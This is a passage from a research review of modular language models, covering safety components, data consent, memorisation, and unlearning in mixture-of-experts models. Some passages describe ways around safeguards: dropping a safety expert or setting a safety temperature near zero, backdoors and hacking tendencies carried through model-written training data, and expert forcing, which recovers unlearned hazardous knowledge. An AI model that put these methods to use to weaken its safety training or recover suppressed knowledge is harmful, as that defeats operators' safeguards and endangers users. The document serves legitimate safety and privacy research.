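The retrained model was slightly worse at refusing harmful requests and much better at answering harmless ones. Morrison and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code weakens safety that a model learned earlier. The same training may make a model less quick to refuse, which would explain both differences. It is uncertain exactly how much the safety expert worsens performance on harmless requests, since another of their tables gives a score of 90.8 on those requests for what appears to be the same model.

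### Who controls a safety component

Whoever supplies a safety component decides what the model should refuse. A clinic needs answers about lethal drug doses that a school may want to block. In *MOSAIC*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that one policy fixed in the weights cannot suit every age group, profession and country. They leave the model's weights unchanged and train a few vectors for each rule. The operator places these vectors before the user's text. In an 8-billion-parameter model, a rule with five vectors consists of about 20,500 numbers.

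The rules tested covered addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex. With one rule active, the model refused 99.8% of the requests it should have refused and 4.3% of those it should have answered. With four active, the figures were 100% and 1.8%. Putting the rules into a written instruction worked much less well, with correct refusals at 76.7% for one rule and 44.5% for four.

This success came from training the rules in combination, because vectors trained independently tended to dominate one another. Each rule's vectors therefore also depend on the other rules' examples, so they are not isolated components. Peng and colleagues also chose requests that ordinary models answer by default. Their rules added restrictions to models that already had general safety training, and the tests do not show that such vectors could replace that training.

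A safety expert may also have little effect on some tokens. In the full BAR model, all five experts run on every token, but the router can give the safety expert a weight close to zero. When the team retrained the router to use only one expert at a time, the safety score was still 86.5, but the mathematics score fell to 12.2. Refusal evidently depends less on the other experts than solving equations does. But most of these tests use openly harmful requests or known tricks, and a router might give the safety expert too little weight when a danger becomes clear only halfway through a long piece of code.

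In *UpSafe°C*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) use the router to detect harmful requests. They find the few layers whose vectors best separate harmful from harmless requests, copy the feed-forward networks there, and train the copies as safety experts on 1,000 harmful requests. They then train the router on those and 915 harmless requests, so that it favours the safety experts only when a request seems harmful. With Llama 3.1, the average safety score rose from 80.8 to 92.6, and general ability stayed almost the same. The measure is lenient, since it counts an answer as safe unless the judging model gave it the worst of five ratings. On disguised harmful requests, about one answer in eleven still received the worst rating.

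The method also lets the operator set a safety temperature, $\tau$, from 0 to 1. The method adds $(0.5-\tau)C$ to the original network's router score, where $C$ is a constant, and divides the opposite amount among the safety experts. A setting near 0 therefore favours the original network even on harmful requests, and the operator can choose it without retraining.

An operator can also leave out a safety component, and might do so because it refuses harmless requests or takes up memory. Ai2 already publishes a code model without the safety expert, and that model scores 75.3 for safety. An institute that runs the model on its own computers can make the component compulsory, but it loses that control once it publishes the parts. Omitting GRAM's virology module is safer, because it makes the model less capable of harm.

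Some designs use components that are unsafe on their own. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) presents SafeMoE, which trains several adapters on unsafe text, then uses a smaller set of safe answers to train a router that combines the adapters to produce safe output. Anyone who copied one adapter without the router would have a component trained to give unsafe answers.

### Safety in the shared weights

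Many developers now train behaviours separately and then combine them in one model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model with 501 billion parameters from the company Reflection. Its developers trained two models from the same starting point, one for coding and other long tasks and one for safety, accuracy and conversation. They then used both as teachers for a third model, the student. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of one teacher. The safety teacher handles all the safety tasks, the coding teacher handles all the coding tasks, and each handles about half of the tasks on following instructions.

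*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) combines twelve specialists in this way, and *Motif 3* (2026) combines seven. The student has one set of weights that learned from all the teachers, so nobody can switch off a specialist afterwards.

The transfer also changes the behaviour. During the safety teacher's reinforcement learning, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% and answers to harmless ones fell by 10.5%, both relative to the earlier level. During the transfer to the student, refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4% and answers to harmless ones rose by 9.9%. Reflection's developers also worried that the student might keep each teacher's behaviour only for prompts that resembled that teacher's tasks. The student still reasoned well when they put hard problems into ordinary conversations, but the safety teacher's style of response sometimes appeared only with strong cues. If refusals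 depended on such cues too, the student might comply with a harmful request that looked like a coding task.

Putting safety in the shared weights still has a clear advantage, because an operator cannot remove it by deleting a file. Training on all the domains together also lets developers balance refusals against useful answers, which may be why the retrained model handled harmless requests better than BAR. Some safety work has to happen before separate components exist. Reflection's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal details from the text for the first stage of training, which affects everything built on that model.

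A separate safety component is easier to improve. If someone finds a new way to trick the model, the developer can retrain one expert and the router without repeating the work on mathematics and code. Outsiders can also see who supplied the safety training and compare the model with and without it. Training safety into shared weights does not make it permanent either, since anyone can train an open model further, and even harmless data can leave a model less safe, as the mathematics-only expert shows.

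A model with many contributors is probably better with basic safety training in the base and separate components for rules that differ between users. The base must then be acceptably safe without any of those components. BAR scored 74.9 without its safety expert, which suggests that general conversation data alone will not make the base safe enough.

### Separate models for different communities

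People also disagree about values that have little to do with safety, and ordinary training tends to push a model towards an average of their preferences. Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, represented different communities with separate small models. They trained six on news and social media from the American left, centre and right, and connected them to a large general model in three ways:

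- For a range of views, every community model comments on the question and the large model summarises the comments.
- For one particular outlook, the large model picks the comment that fits it best and answers on that basis.
- For the spread of opinion in a population, the large model answers once with each comment, and the program averages the probabilities, weighted by each community's share of the population.

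This design separates the components more completely than BAR does. The community models share no layers trained after their common starting point and exchange only text with the large model, so the operator can delete one without leaving a trace in the others, and can add one just as easily. Adding a model trained on Asian cultural material reduced the distance between the system's answers and survey responses from the relevant countries by 5.2%, and adding one trained on African material reduced it by 6.7%.

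Removing a community changes what the whole system expresses. Suppose three communities make up 50%, 30% and 20% of a population, and their models produce a "yes" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The weighted average is 0.59. If the smallest community withdraws and the operator rescales the other weights, the average rises to 0.71. The system would then overstate the population's support for "yes" because the community most opposed to it had left.

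The large model also strongly influences the result. On average, its summaries reflected only 51% of the community comments, and 34% of their sentences contained material that none of the comments supported. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) warns that a poorly designed interface can reduce the diverse views a system produces to a single view.

Later papers have used the idea in different ways. *Whispers of Many Shores* (2025) draws on it for a system of cooperating cultural experts, and *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) uses it as a baseline for medical questions. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present several views directly. This removes the need for a separate summariser, but a community no longer has its own component to correct or withdraw.

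Feng and colleagues recognise that a hateful group could also train a community model. They want operators to reject models built for malicious purposes and to watch for collections that reinforce stereotypes. Someone therefore has to set limits that apply to every community, including those that disagree with the limits.

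## What a data owner consents to

An institute can decide which components to accept, but it cannot consent on patients' behalf to the use of medical letters. Premise 2, on consent, requires agreement from someone entitled to give it. Separate components do make narrower consent possible, since a contributor can allow its component in one setting and refuse it in another. Shi and colleagues mention licences that forbid commercial use, and toxic text that helps researchers detect abuse but is unsuitable for a model for the general public.

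### Consent, licences and other permissions

Much of the thinking about consent comes from medicine. *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), by Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, distinguishes two meanings of the term. In the first, people consent when they intentionally authorise something they understand well, without others controlling their choice. In the second, consent is whatever an institution's rules accept, such as a signed form, which a hospital can easily get from a patient who doesn't understand it.

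The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has similar conditions. Article 4(11) of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear action. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026) explains that scrolling through a web page is not enough, but ticking a box can be. Under Article 7, an organisation that relies on consent must be able to prove it. People may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

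Consent is only one of several kinds of permission:

| Permission | Who gives it | What it covers | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent under the GDPR | The data subject | Specific uses of personal data | The person can withdraw it at any time |
| Copyright licence | The owner of the rights | Copying or adapting a work | The licence sets the terms, and many open licences are irrevocable |
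| Legitimate interest under the GDPR | Nobody; the organisation weighs its interests against those of the data subjects | Uses necessary for that interest | The person can object |

For a newspaper, consent is mostly a matter of licensing. It may own its staff's articles but not the agency reports, freelance work and readers' letters in its archive, so it must check what it can license to the institute. The people its articles describe have usually given no permission. Online platforms raise a similar problem because their users write the posts. Reddit, for example, could act as a contributor of its users' posts, and in 2023 it restricted other companies' use of them, including for training language models.

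Consent may soon matter less in European law. On 21 October 2026, the EU's member states agreed on a proposal to let developers process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), many developers already rely on this basis, though its legality is disputed. *AI* (2026), by the privacy campaign group noyb, calls the proposal "digital expropriation". The European Parliament will probably settle its own position in February 2027. If the proposal passes, a component trained on many people's data without their consent might be legal, but it would not meet premise 2.

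### The hospital and its patients

A hospital that trains a model on its own computers does not have to share its discharge letters with other organisations, but it still needs a legal basis for the training, because training is itself a use of the patients' data. For health data, Article 9 of the GDPR also requires explicit consent or another specific exception, such as one for scientific research.

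Patients may find it hard to refuse a hospital that is treating them. Bird & Bird, a law firm, advises organisations not to rely on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, especially if the organisation is a public authority. A consent box on the admission form would be a poor basis for training a model. The hospital would do better to ask after treatment, in a separate request, and make clear that refusing will not affect future care.

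The request must also describe the use. White & Case's *Data Privacy and Cybersecurity* explains that blanket consent is invalid if it does not specify the exact purpose. One component can serve several purposes, so the hospital would have to name each one.

If a hospital asks every patient for consent, it might be left with too little text to train an expert. Shi and colleagues trained each expert on 50 billion tokens. If a discharge letter has 1,000 tokens, that is 50 million letters, or 10 million letters used five times each. Few hospitals could get consent for that many. An adapter can learn from much less text, so it may suit a hospital that wants to use only consenting patients' letters. Patients who agree may differ from those who refuse, and the component would then reflect some groups better than others.

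A law or an ethics committee might instead authorise the hospital to use the letters without asking each patient. This may be justified for research that helps future patients. But the hospital should describe the component as authorised rather than consented to, because patients would otherwise assume somebody had asked the people in the letters.

### What a component reveals about its data

To make an informed decision, patients also need to know that the component's parameters leave the hospital, even though the letters stay there, and that parameters can contain memorised text. Shi and colleagues tested for this with 10,000 documents from their mathematics set. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of each document and had it generate 256 more, ten times per document. They counted a document as extracted if any of the ten continuations was at least 90% similar to the original, based on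 the number of characters someone would have to change to match the two.

Researchers extracted 0.1% of the 10,000 documents from a public model that had not been trained on the mathematics set, probably because some openings have only one likely continuation. They extracted 1.6% from the mathematics expert alone and 0.7% from FlexOlmo with that expert included. Training therefore exposed about 150 documents in the expert alone and about 60 in the combined model. If the institute publishes the model, the higher figure is the safer guide, because anyone who downloads it can change the router to favour one expert.

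Shi and colleagues think these rates are probably an upper bound for their datasets. The mathematics set was the smallest, and its expert was trained on all of it three times. But when they tried the attack on a model trained on a small dataset 100 times, they extracted only 60% of the data, so the attack may miss some memorised text. The test also doesn't count short leaks, such as a single sentence naming a patient and her diagnosis, which could do more harm than a page of copied algebra. Discharge letters often begin with the patient's name and date of birth, which an acquaintance could enter as a prompt.

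For private data, Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the result of training. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by one letter, and let $F$ be a training procedure that involves chance. $F$ is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible trained components,

$$\Pr[F(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[F(D') \in S] + \delta$$

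Here $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. Suppose an attack would produce a certain sentence about a patient with probability 0.001 if the hospital left out her letter. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, including the letter can raise this probability to at most 0.0027. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is almost 3,000, so the upper limit exceeds 1 and no longer restricts the probability. Protection also weakens if the patient has several letters. For five letters, $\varepsilon = 1$ becomes $\varepsilon = 5$, which allows a factor of 148.

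To achieve this, the training program usually computes a separate gradient for each letter, shrinks any gradient above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. This takes more computation and makes the model learn less from the same text. Shi and colleagues did not train an expert this way, so the effect on FlexOlmo is unknown. Google's VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in 2025 and trained this way from the start, performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. An expert might lose less performance because it builds on an ordinary public model. But a hospital's most valuable letters may describe rare diseases, and differential privacy makes it hardest to learn things that appear in only a few letters.

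A less demanding option is the Goldfish method, which leaves some tokens out of the training loss so that the model is never trained to predict a whole passage. *Apertus*, which describes a family of open Swiss models, reports that the method strongly suppresses verbatim recall while preserving performance. But the method does not give patients a mathematical guarantee.

### Agreeing to be combined with others

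The newspaper can inspect its own component before agreeing to share it, but it cannot foresee what the institute will combine it with. With 20 components, 524,288 possible configurations include the newspaper's component, and more contributors may join later.

There is a good case for letting one agreement cover every configuration. A news agency that sells a report to a hundred newspapers accepts some uncertainty about where it will appear and sets its price accordingly, rather than approving every page. The newspaper contributing data has lawyers and can do the same. Its component stays the same whichever other components run with it, and the institute could hardly build anything if every contributor had to approve every configuration.

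The case against starts from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that people consent to an action under a particular description, and so don't necessarily agree to everything that follows from it. The newspaper agreed to share a component trained on its reporting. Combined with a component trained on propaganda, it might help produce false stories in the newspaper's style. If neither component did this alone, the editors could not have discovered the danger by testing their own. On O'Neill's view, their consent to sharing the component would not cover this use.

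For an organisation that understands the risk, the first argument seems stronger. A broad licence can be valid without describing every result in advance, as long as it makes clear that the institute may add contributors and run components together. The newspaper can also set limits that the institute's software can enforce, such as allowing only non-commercial use or barring its component from running with a particular other one. A ban on one pair rules out a quarter of all configurations, which is two of the eight when there are three components.

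Patients' position is different because combining components can reveal something new about them. Suppose the hospital removes all names from its letters. One letter describes a cyclist with an unusual injury, and the newspaper named a cyclist hurt in an accident that day. A model using both components might connect the two. A patient who agreed to share an anonymous letter for medical use has not agreed to this, and the newspaper cannot consent for her by granting a broad licence. The hospital should therefore specify in its request which kinds of component may run beside its own, and the institute should ask again before adding a kind that the request did not cover.

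### A base that nobody agreed to

Even if every contributor and patient agrees, all the components still rely on the base model. The public text behind FlexOlmo comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies web pages on a huge scale. Shi and colleagues treat this text as free of restrictions, but the people who wrote it never agreed to its use in training a model.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) points to a sharp rise since mid-2023 in the number of websites that block AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. Shayne Longpre and others estimated in 2024 that about 28% of the most actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used web collection, blocked these crawlers completely. Blocking shows that a site's owner objects, but the owner may not have written the text, and a site that does not block crawlers has not necessarily agreed to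 anything.

In a 2023 survey by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, 90% of respondents thought authors should be paid when developers train AI on their work. The British government later asked whether developers should be free to train on copyrighted work unless its owner opts out. Of those who answered its online questionnaire, 88% wanted to require a licence in every case, and 3% supported the opt-out. People with strong views were probably more likely to respond to both surveys. Neither shows whether creators would be more willing to contribute to a component they could later remove.

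### Models trained on openly licensed text

The institute could avoid much of this problem by building its base from text in the public domain or under open licences. Kandpal and colleagues collected eight terabytes of such text from 30 kinds of source, including research papers, government documents, old books and computer code. They used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion.

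Hugging Face's *Comma v0.1-2T* compares the model of that name with three models of similar size that other developers trained on 2 trillion tokens of mostly unlicensed text. Its table separates programming scores from the rest.

| Model | Average of all eleven tests | Two programming tests | Nine other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekLLM | 58.8 | 43.5 | 62.2 |
| Comma | 57.4 | 42.9 | 60.6 |
| Llama 2 | 55.8 | 27.3 | 62.1 |
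| OLMo Twin | 51.6 | 22.9 | 58.0 |

Comma leads Llama 2 on average only because of its programming scores. It does worst on HellaSwag, a test of how everyday situations continue, with 64.4 against 76.2 for Llama 2. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that open text contains too few personal blogs and pages about hobbies or sport. Llama 2 is also an old model, and the newer Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than Comma on most tests. There may not be enough open text to catch up by training longer, because the larger Comma run already repeated some sources up to 16 times.

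The gap is clearer in a more controlled comparison. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters in the same way on 300 billion tokens from different collections. Training on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, gave an average score of 0.57 across 11 tests, compared with 0.50 for the Comma text and 0.47 for the English part of Common Corpus, another open collection.

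A third collection came much closer, with 0.56. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) combines openly licensed text with government websites and a large amount of text written by other models. Nguyen and colleagues report that it beats FineWeb-Edu on a slightly different set of tests. But Nezhurina and colleagues show that it catches up almost entirely through its scores on two tests that reward practice with questions and instructions. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu leads by 0.64 to 0.59. Some of the government pages have no explicit licence, and Nguyen and colleagues rely on a fair-use argument for them. The collection reduces legal risk, but not all the owners of its text gave permission.

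Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that an author who chose an open licence had not necessarily thought about language models. But many of these licences allow use in media and formats not yet invented, so they may well permit training. A licence also does not protect the people a text describes. The Common Pile includes 40 million pages of American court decisions, and the people in those cases did not choose to appear in them. Its filters remove email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, but not names.

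Larger projects have relied more on data being openly available than on permission. The developers of Apertus trained its models on 15 trillion tokens of openly available text, after removing pages from sites that had told AI crawlers to stay away, including sites that did so only after their pages had been collected. This respects refusals but does not require consent. The team released version 1.5 in July 2026. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that Apertus has improved and that the Swiss canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents. But its largest model, with 70 billion parameters, remains well behind similar open models in programming, mathematics and reasoning.

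*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes another recent model, Soofi S, whose training data shows how much openness and consent can differ. A strict definition of open AI requires that anyone may redistribute all the training data. Soofi S doesn't meet it because 1.3% of the tokens in its first training phase came from one collection that its developers licensed commercially from a company called Genios. The web pages in its training data do meet it because they are available to everybody, though nobody asked their authors for consent. Under Premise 2, the licensed collection would be preferable. Replacing the web pages would be difficult because the largest collection of openly licensed German text, described in *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025), has about 155 billion tokens, less than a sixth of what FlexOlmo's public model trained on.

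An open base already looks practical for a small modular model in English. The first Comma model has as many parameters as FlexOlmo's public model and was trained on as many tokens. Contributors could supply some of what it lacks, including everyday writing. The institute might also have to replace GritLM-7B, which sets the router's starting values in FlexOlmo. When Shi and colleagues used the public model for this instead, the programming score fell from 18.2 to 8.7, so a fully open version might also do somewhat worse at programming.

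### Text written by other models

A contributor who lacks suitable text may have another model write some. Kandpal and colleagues excluded such text because it is unclear whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed data. Nguyen and colleagues accepted it if the model had a permissive licence. But a licence on a model's parameters does not show that the people who wrote the training data consented to its use.

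Model-written text can also carry traits that nobody can see by reading it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and others described this effect, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a student model on the numbers alone, and it often came to prefer the same animal.

Later experiments disagree about how widespread the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it depends on the size of the adapter and disappears when all the student's parameters can change. In one test, the open model Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals before training, and in 50.4% after training with a rank-32 adapter on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The figure fell to 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard instruction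 that had preceded every training example.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight new training tasks, though not for every animal. When the student learned from summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost every time, but one for giraffes never did. The paper also presents a method for blocking such transfer without harming performance on the task. *Beyond Owls* (2026) showed that more serious traits can transfer, including a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular signal) and a tendency to hack, but found that small changes in the set-up matter a great deal.

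Traits seem to pass less easily between different base models. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), training Qwen on numbers generated by an OLMo model did not increase its preference for the animals the OLMo model preferred. But *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that ordinary-looking text can transfer positive sentiment about places or politicians between model families under some conditions.

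These results matter for modular models because all the contributors start from the same base. Suppose the hospital has too few letters, so it uses the base with the newspaper's adapter to write practice letters and then trains its own adapter on them. Some of what the newspaper's adapter learned could pass into the hospital's, even if no practice letter mentions the news. The newspaper never agreed to this, and deleting its adapter would leave the trait in the hospital's. A full-size FlexOlmo expert may be less vulnerable than an adapter, if Nief and colleagues are right, but nobody seems to have tested one. Contributors should therefore record which model wrote any artificial text and which components were active, and get permission from the owners of those components before training on it.

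## Whether removing a component removes its data's influence

People who agree to the use of their data may later change their minds. Premise 3, on removal, is that taking out a component leaves the model as if the component's data had never been used. Whether this is true depends on what the institute does with the component and how it built the rest of the model.

### Switching off, deleting and erasing

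If the hospital wants to leave, the institute can do three things. It can switch off the hospital's component, which stops it from running but keeps the file. It can delete the component by destroying every copy it holds of the component's parameters. Or it can erase the influence of the hospital's letters, so that nothing left in the model depends on them.

Any of these can happen without the others. Switching off a FlexOlmo expert whose router nobody has tuned frees the running model from the influence of that expert's training letters, but an employee could switch the expert back on. Deleting BAR's code expert removes it permanently, but the code data still influence the averaged layers.

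Some methods switch off parts of models that have no separate components. In *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) look for neurons whose activity varies most across texts on an unwanted subject, then train small gates that multiply each neuron's output by a number between 0 and 1. The gates averaged 0.01 to 0.06 on unwanted text and 0.79 to 0.85 on other text. When the team tried to extract the forgotten knowledge, the model scored 0.052 for recall, compared with 0.250 for the best rival method. The method never changes the original weights, so anyone who removes the gates gets the original model back, although Prenkaj and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is gone.

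Researchers use the word "unlearning" for attempts to erase influence. Let $A$ be a training procedure, $D$ all the training data, $D_f$ the data to remove and $U$ the removal procedure. Unlearning is exact if

$$U(A(D), D_f) \overset{d}{=} A(D \setminus D_f)$$

where the sign in the middle means that both sides have the same probability distribution, as the standard set by Bourtoule and colleagues requires.

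Unlearning is approximate if the changed model is only similar to one retrained without the removed data. A strict version puts a numerical limit on the difference, much as differential privacy does, but Prenkaj and colleagues consider such guarantees impractical for language models. Researchers usually test whether the changed model does badly on the removed material and well on everything else.

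Bourtoule and colleagues point out that differential privacy during the original training limits each record's contribution without reducing it to zero, and that a setting that did so would keep the model from learning anything. Differential privacy is therefore no substitute for unlearning.

### When deletion is exact

For a model made of isolated components, deleting a file can be enough for exact unlearning. As before, each component is $c_i = F(D_i, P, \omega_i)$, where $P$ is the public material, and a fixed rule $G$ combines the components in a set $S$. In FlexOlmo, $c_i$ includes the expert's router rows. If contributor $k$ leaves and the institute deletes $c_k$, the remaining model is

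$$M_{S \setminus \{k\}} = G\big(P, \{F(D_i, P, \omega_i) : i \in S,\ i \neq k\}\big)$$

The data $D_k$ do not appear on the right-hand side. If contributor $k$ had never joined, the institute would have computed the same expression from the same inputs. The two models are therefore identical for every choice of random numbers, so their distributions are identical too. Subtracting a stored task vector from a simple sum of task vectors is exact for the same reason.

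The proof fails as soon as any remaining number depends on $D_k$. This happens if

- the institute tunes the router after merging, since the other rows then adapt to the removed component;
- the institute averages shared layers from all the training runs, as in BAR;
- someone trains another component on text that the combined model wrote while $c_k$ was on;
- the institute chooses settings, such as how many experts run at once, by testing the full set of components; or
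- the base model had already trained on some of $D_k$.

These failures can preserve very different amounts of information about the removed data. A choice among eight settings can carry at most three bits of information about the hospital's letters, while BAR's averaged layers can carry far more. The remedy is always to return to the last point that the removed data had not affected and repeat the later steps without that data. Choosing a setting again takes little work, but retraining the base model may take weeks.

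The proof also takes the set of remaining contributors as given, so it does not cover the removed data's effect on people's decisions to stay or leave. Suppose the hospital's component reveals a patient's name, the code host leaves in protest, and then the hospital leaves too. No remaining parameter depends on the hospital's letters, but deleting the hospital's component does not restore the code component, which the model lacks only because of those letters.

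### SISA and the cost of retraining

In 2019, Bourtoule and colleagues introduced the idea of splitting up training to make data easier to remove. In their method, SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated"), a company divides its training records at random into groups called shards and trains a separate model on each. It classifies a new case by combining the models' predictions in a vote. When somebody withdraws, the company retrains only the model whose shard contained that person's record.

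Suppose the company has a million records split evenly into ten shards. To remove one record, it retrains one model on 99,999 records instead of 999,999, a tenth of the work. Handling ten requests one after another takes about as much computation as one full retraining, compared with ten full retrainings without shards.

If the company collects ten requests before retraining, a given shard is unaffected with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, so the company still has to retrain 6.5 of the ten models on average. With 30 requests the average is 9.6, and dividing the data into shards saves almost no retraining.

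Slicing reduces the work further. The company adds each shard's data in stages and saves a copy of the model before adding each slice, so it can restart from the last copy made before the withdrawn record was added. With ten slices and the same number of passes over the data at each stage, the company must repeat 18% of the shard's training to remove a record in the last slice and all of it to remove a record in the first, with an average of 70%. A company that can predict which people are likely to withdraw can put their records in the later slices.

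The loss of accuracy depends on the task. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on two simple tasks, classifying shoppers by their purchases and reading house numbers in photographs. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of object, the share of photographs for which the right answer was among the model's top five fell by 19.45 points, because each model had seen too few examples of each object. Starting from a model already trained on other images reduced the loss to about two points, but retraining a shard does not remove data from that starting model. A shared base gives separate components a similar benefit and has the same drawback.

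Bourtoule and colleagues also considered replacing the vote with a trained controller that would select which model to use for each case. It improved accuracy only modestly, and the company would have had to retrain it whenever anyone in its training data withdrew. FlexOlmo's router does much the same job, but it doesn't need this retraining as long as nobody tunes it.

FlexOlmo also divides the data by owner, whereas SISA divides it at random. Because SISA's shards resemble one another, the model loses almost no ability when the developer removes a record, but the developer has to retrain. In FlexOlmo, the developer can remove an owner's component without retraining, but the model loses whatever it could learn only from that owner's data.

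### FlexOlmo without its news expert

When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert from FlexOlmo, the model became worse at writing news articles, while its performance on unrelated tasks stayed almost the same. The expert's contribution had been modest, because the public model already wrote news fairly well.

The test shows that an institute can remove one expert without damaging the others, but not that the influence of the news articles is gone. If the institute had tuned the router with the news expert in place and deleted the expert afterwards, the other router rows would still depend on the news data, but the scores would probably look much the same. They would also look the same if the institute had only switched the expert off.

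If news writing does not get worse after the removal, it would be equally wrong to conclude that the removal failed, because a model can also learn that style from public text.

Whether a removal is exact depends on how the institute computed the remaining parameters. The institute cannot determine this from test scores. It cannot determine it from the parameters alone either, because training on different data can occasionally produce the same model, as Bourtoule and colleagues note. But it can rebuild the model from its stored components without the news expert and compare the result with the model it is running. If the two files are identical and the training records for the remaining components are accurate, the news data have left no trace in the running model.

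### Unlearning when experts trained together

An ordinary mixture-of-experts has no expert to delete when one owner leaves, so developers have to rely on approximate unlearning. A typical method trains the finished model further on

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

Lowering this total makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted material while keeping it good at predicting other text. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

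Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *SEUF* that unlearning can appear to succeed by changing which experts run. Six to nine of the 64 experts in a layer processed most of the tokens on a narrow subject. As unlearning went on, the router sent those tokens to other experts. The experts that held the knowledge then missed most of the training, which instead damaged experts that had little to do with the subject.

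In one model, Qwen1.5-MoE, the simplest unlearning method cut accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge from 41.9% to 29.5%, where guessing would give 25%. But it also cut accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, from 59.8% to 33.9%. Freezing the router did not solve the problem, because the router selects experts based on vectors from earlier layers, and unlearning changes those too.

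SEUF selects the expert most involved in the subject to be removed and changes only that expert and its router row. A penalty keeps the router sending text about the subject to that expert. Zhuang and colleagues report that this preserved up to 35% more general ability than the standard methods while changing 0.06% of the parameters.

In *GRIP*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) checked how much knowledge remained in the original experts. Their attack, expert forcing, makes the model use the experts it would have chosen before unlearning. This raised accuracy on hazardous questions from 26% to 37% after ordinary unlearning, and from 25% to 33% after SEUF.

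GRIP prevents most of this by restricting how the router can change. Let $\Delta_j$ be the change to expert $j$'s router row and $x$ the vector of a token from text that the model should still handle well. If expert $j$ ran on $x$ before unlearning, GRIP requires $\Delta_j \cdot x = 0$, so the expert's score stays the same. If it did not run, its score may rise, but not enough to displace an expert that did. For example, if expert $j$ scored 1.4 and the lowest-scoring expert that ran scored 2.0, expert $j$'s score can rise by almost 0.6. The experts' own parameters can still change freely, so most of the forgetting has to happen there.

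Zhu and colleagues measured the overlap between the experts chosen before and after unlearning, where 1 means no change. The overlap fell as low as 0.21 without GRIP but was at least 0.94 with it. With GRIP, expert forcing raised accuracy only from 24% to 27%. GRIP made unlearning take 1.71 times as long, or 1.21 times as long in a version that corrects the router once at the end.

GRIP is still far from exact unlearning. Zhu and colleagues apply the restrictions to small batches of text and give no formal guarantee. They also deliberately preserve the original router's choices, even though the forgotten data helped shape that router. A model retrained without those data might well send tokens to different experts.

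*Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses another cause of damage. An expert learns only from the tokens it receives. If it receives 40% of the tokens on the unwanted subject but only 5% of the general text meant to protect other abilities, the forgetting signal reaches it eight times as often as the protective one. Raising $\lambda$ would strengthen the protection for every expert, including those that already have enough. Their method, TRACE, instead selects all the experts used unusually often for the subject and gives more weight to the general tokens that reach them. This added about 5% to the training time.

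The team tested the methods on Qwen1.5-MoE. The standard method in the table uses the loss given above.

| Method | Hazardous questions, % correct | MMLU, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.9 | 59.5 |
| Standard method | 25.6 | 23.0 |
| SEUF | 26.1 | 49.2 |
| TRACE | 27.1 | 58.2 |

Most of TRACE's advantage seems to come from working on several experts instead of one, since it scored 57.3 on MMLU even without the extra weights. Xie and colleagues did not compare TRACE with GRIP. Low scores on the hazardous questions do not show whether expert forcing would recover the knowledge. Suppressed knowledge can return in other ways, such as through brief fine-tuning, as GRAM's recovery test showed.

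Expert forcing would also work on a modular model if the institute only set the router to ignore the hospital's expert. Anyone with the model's files could run the expert again with everything it had learned. Deleting the expert from those files prevents this.

### Removing one patient or one article

Most people who ask for removal want much less than a whole component removed. For example, a patient wants her letters taken out, or a journalist wants to withdraw one article. Deleting the hospital's component would satisfy the patient, but it would also remove everything the model had learned from other people's letters.

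Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, avoided this by keeping restricted text out of the parameters. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on public-domain and permissively licensed text. They put the restricted text in a datastore, a searchable collection that the model consults while it runs. For every token of that text, the datastore holds the token and a vector that represents the passage before it.

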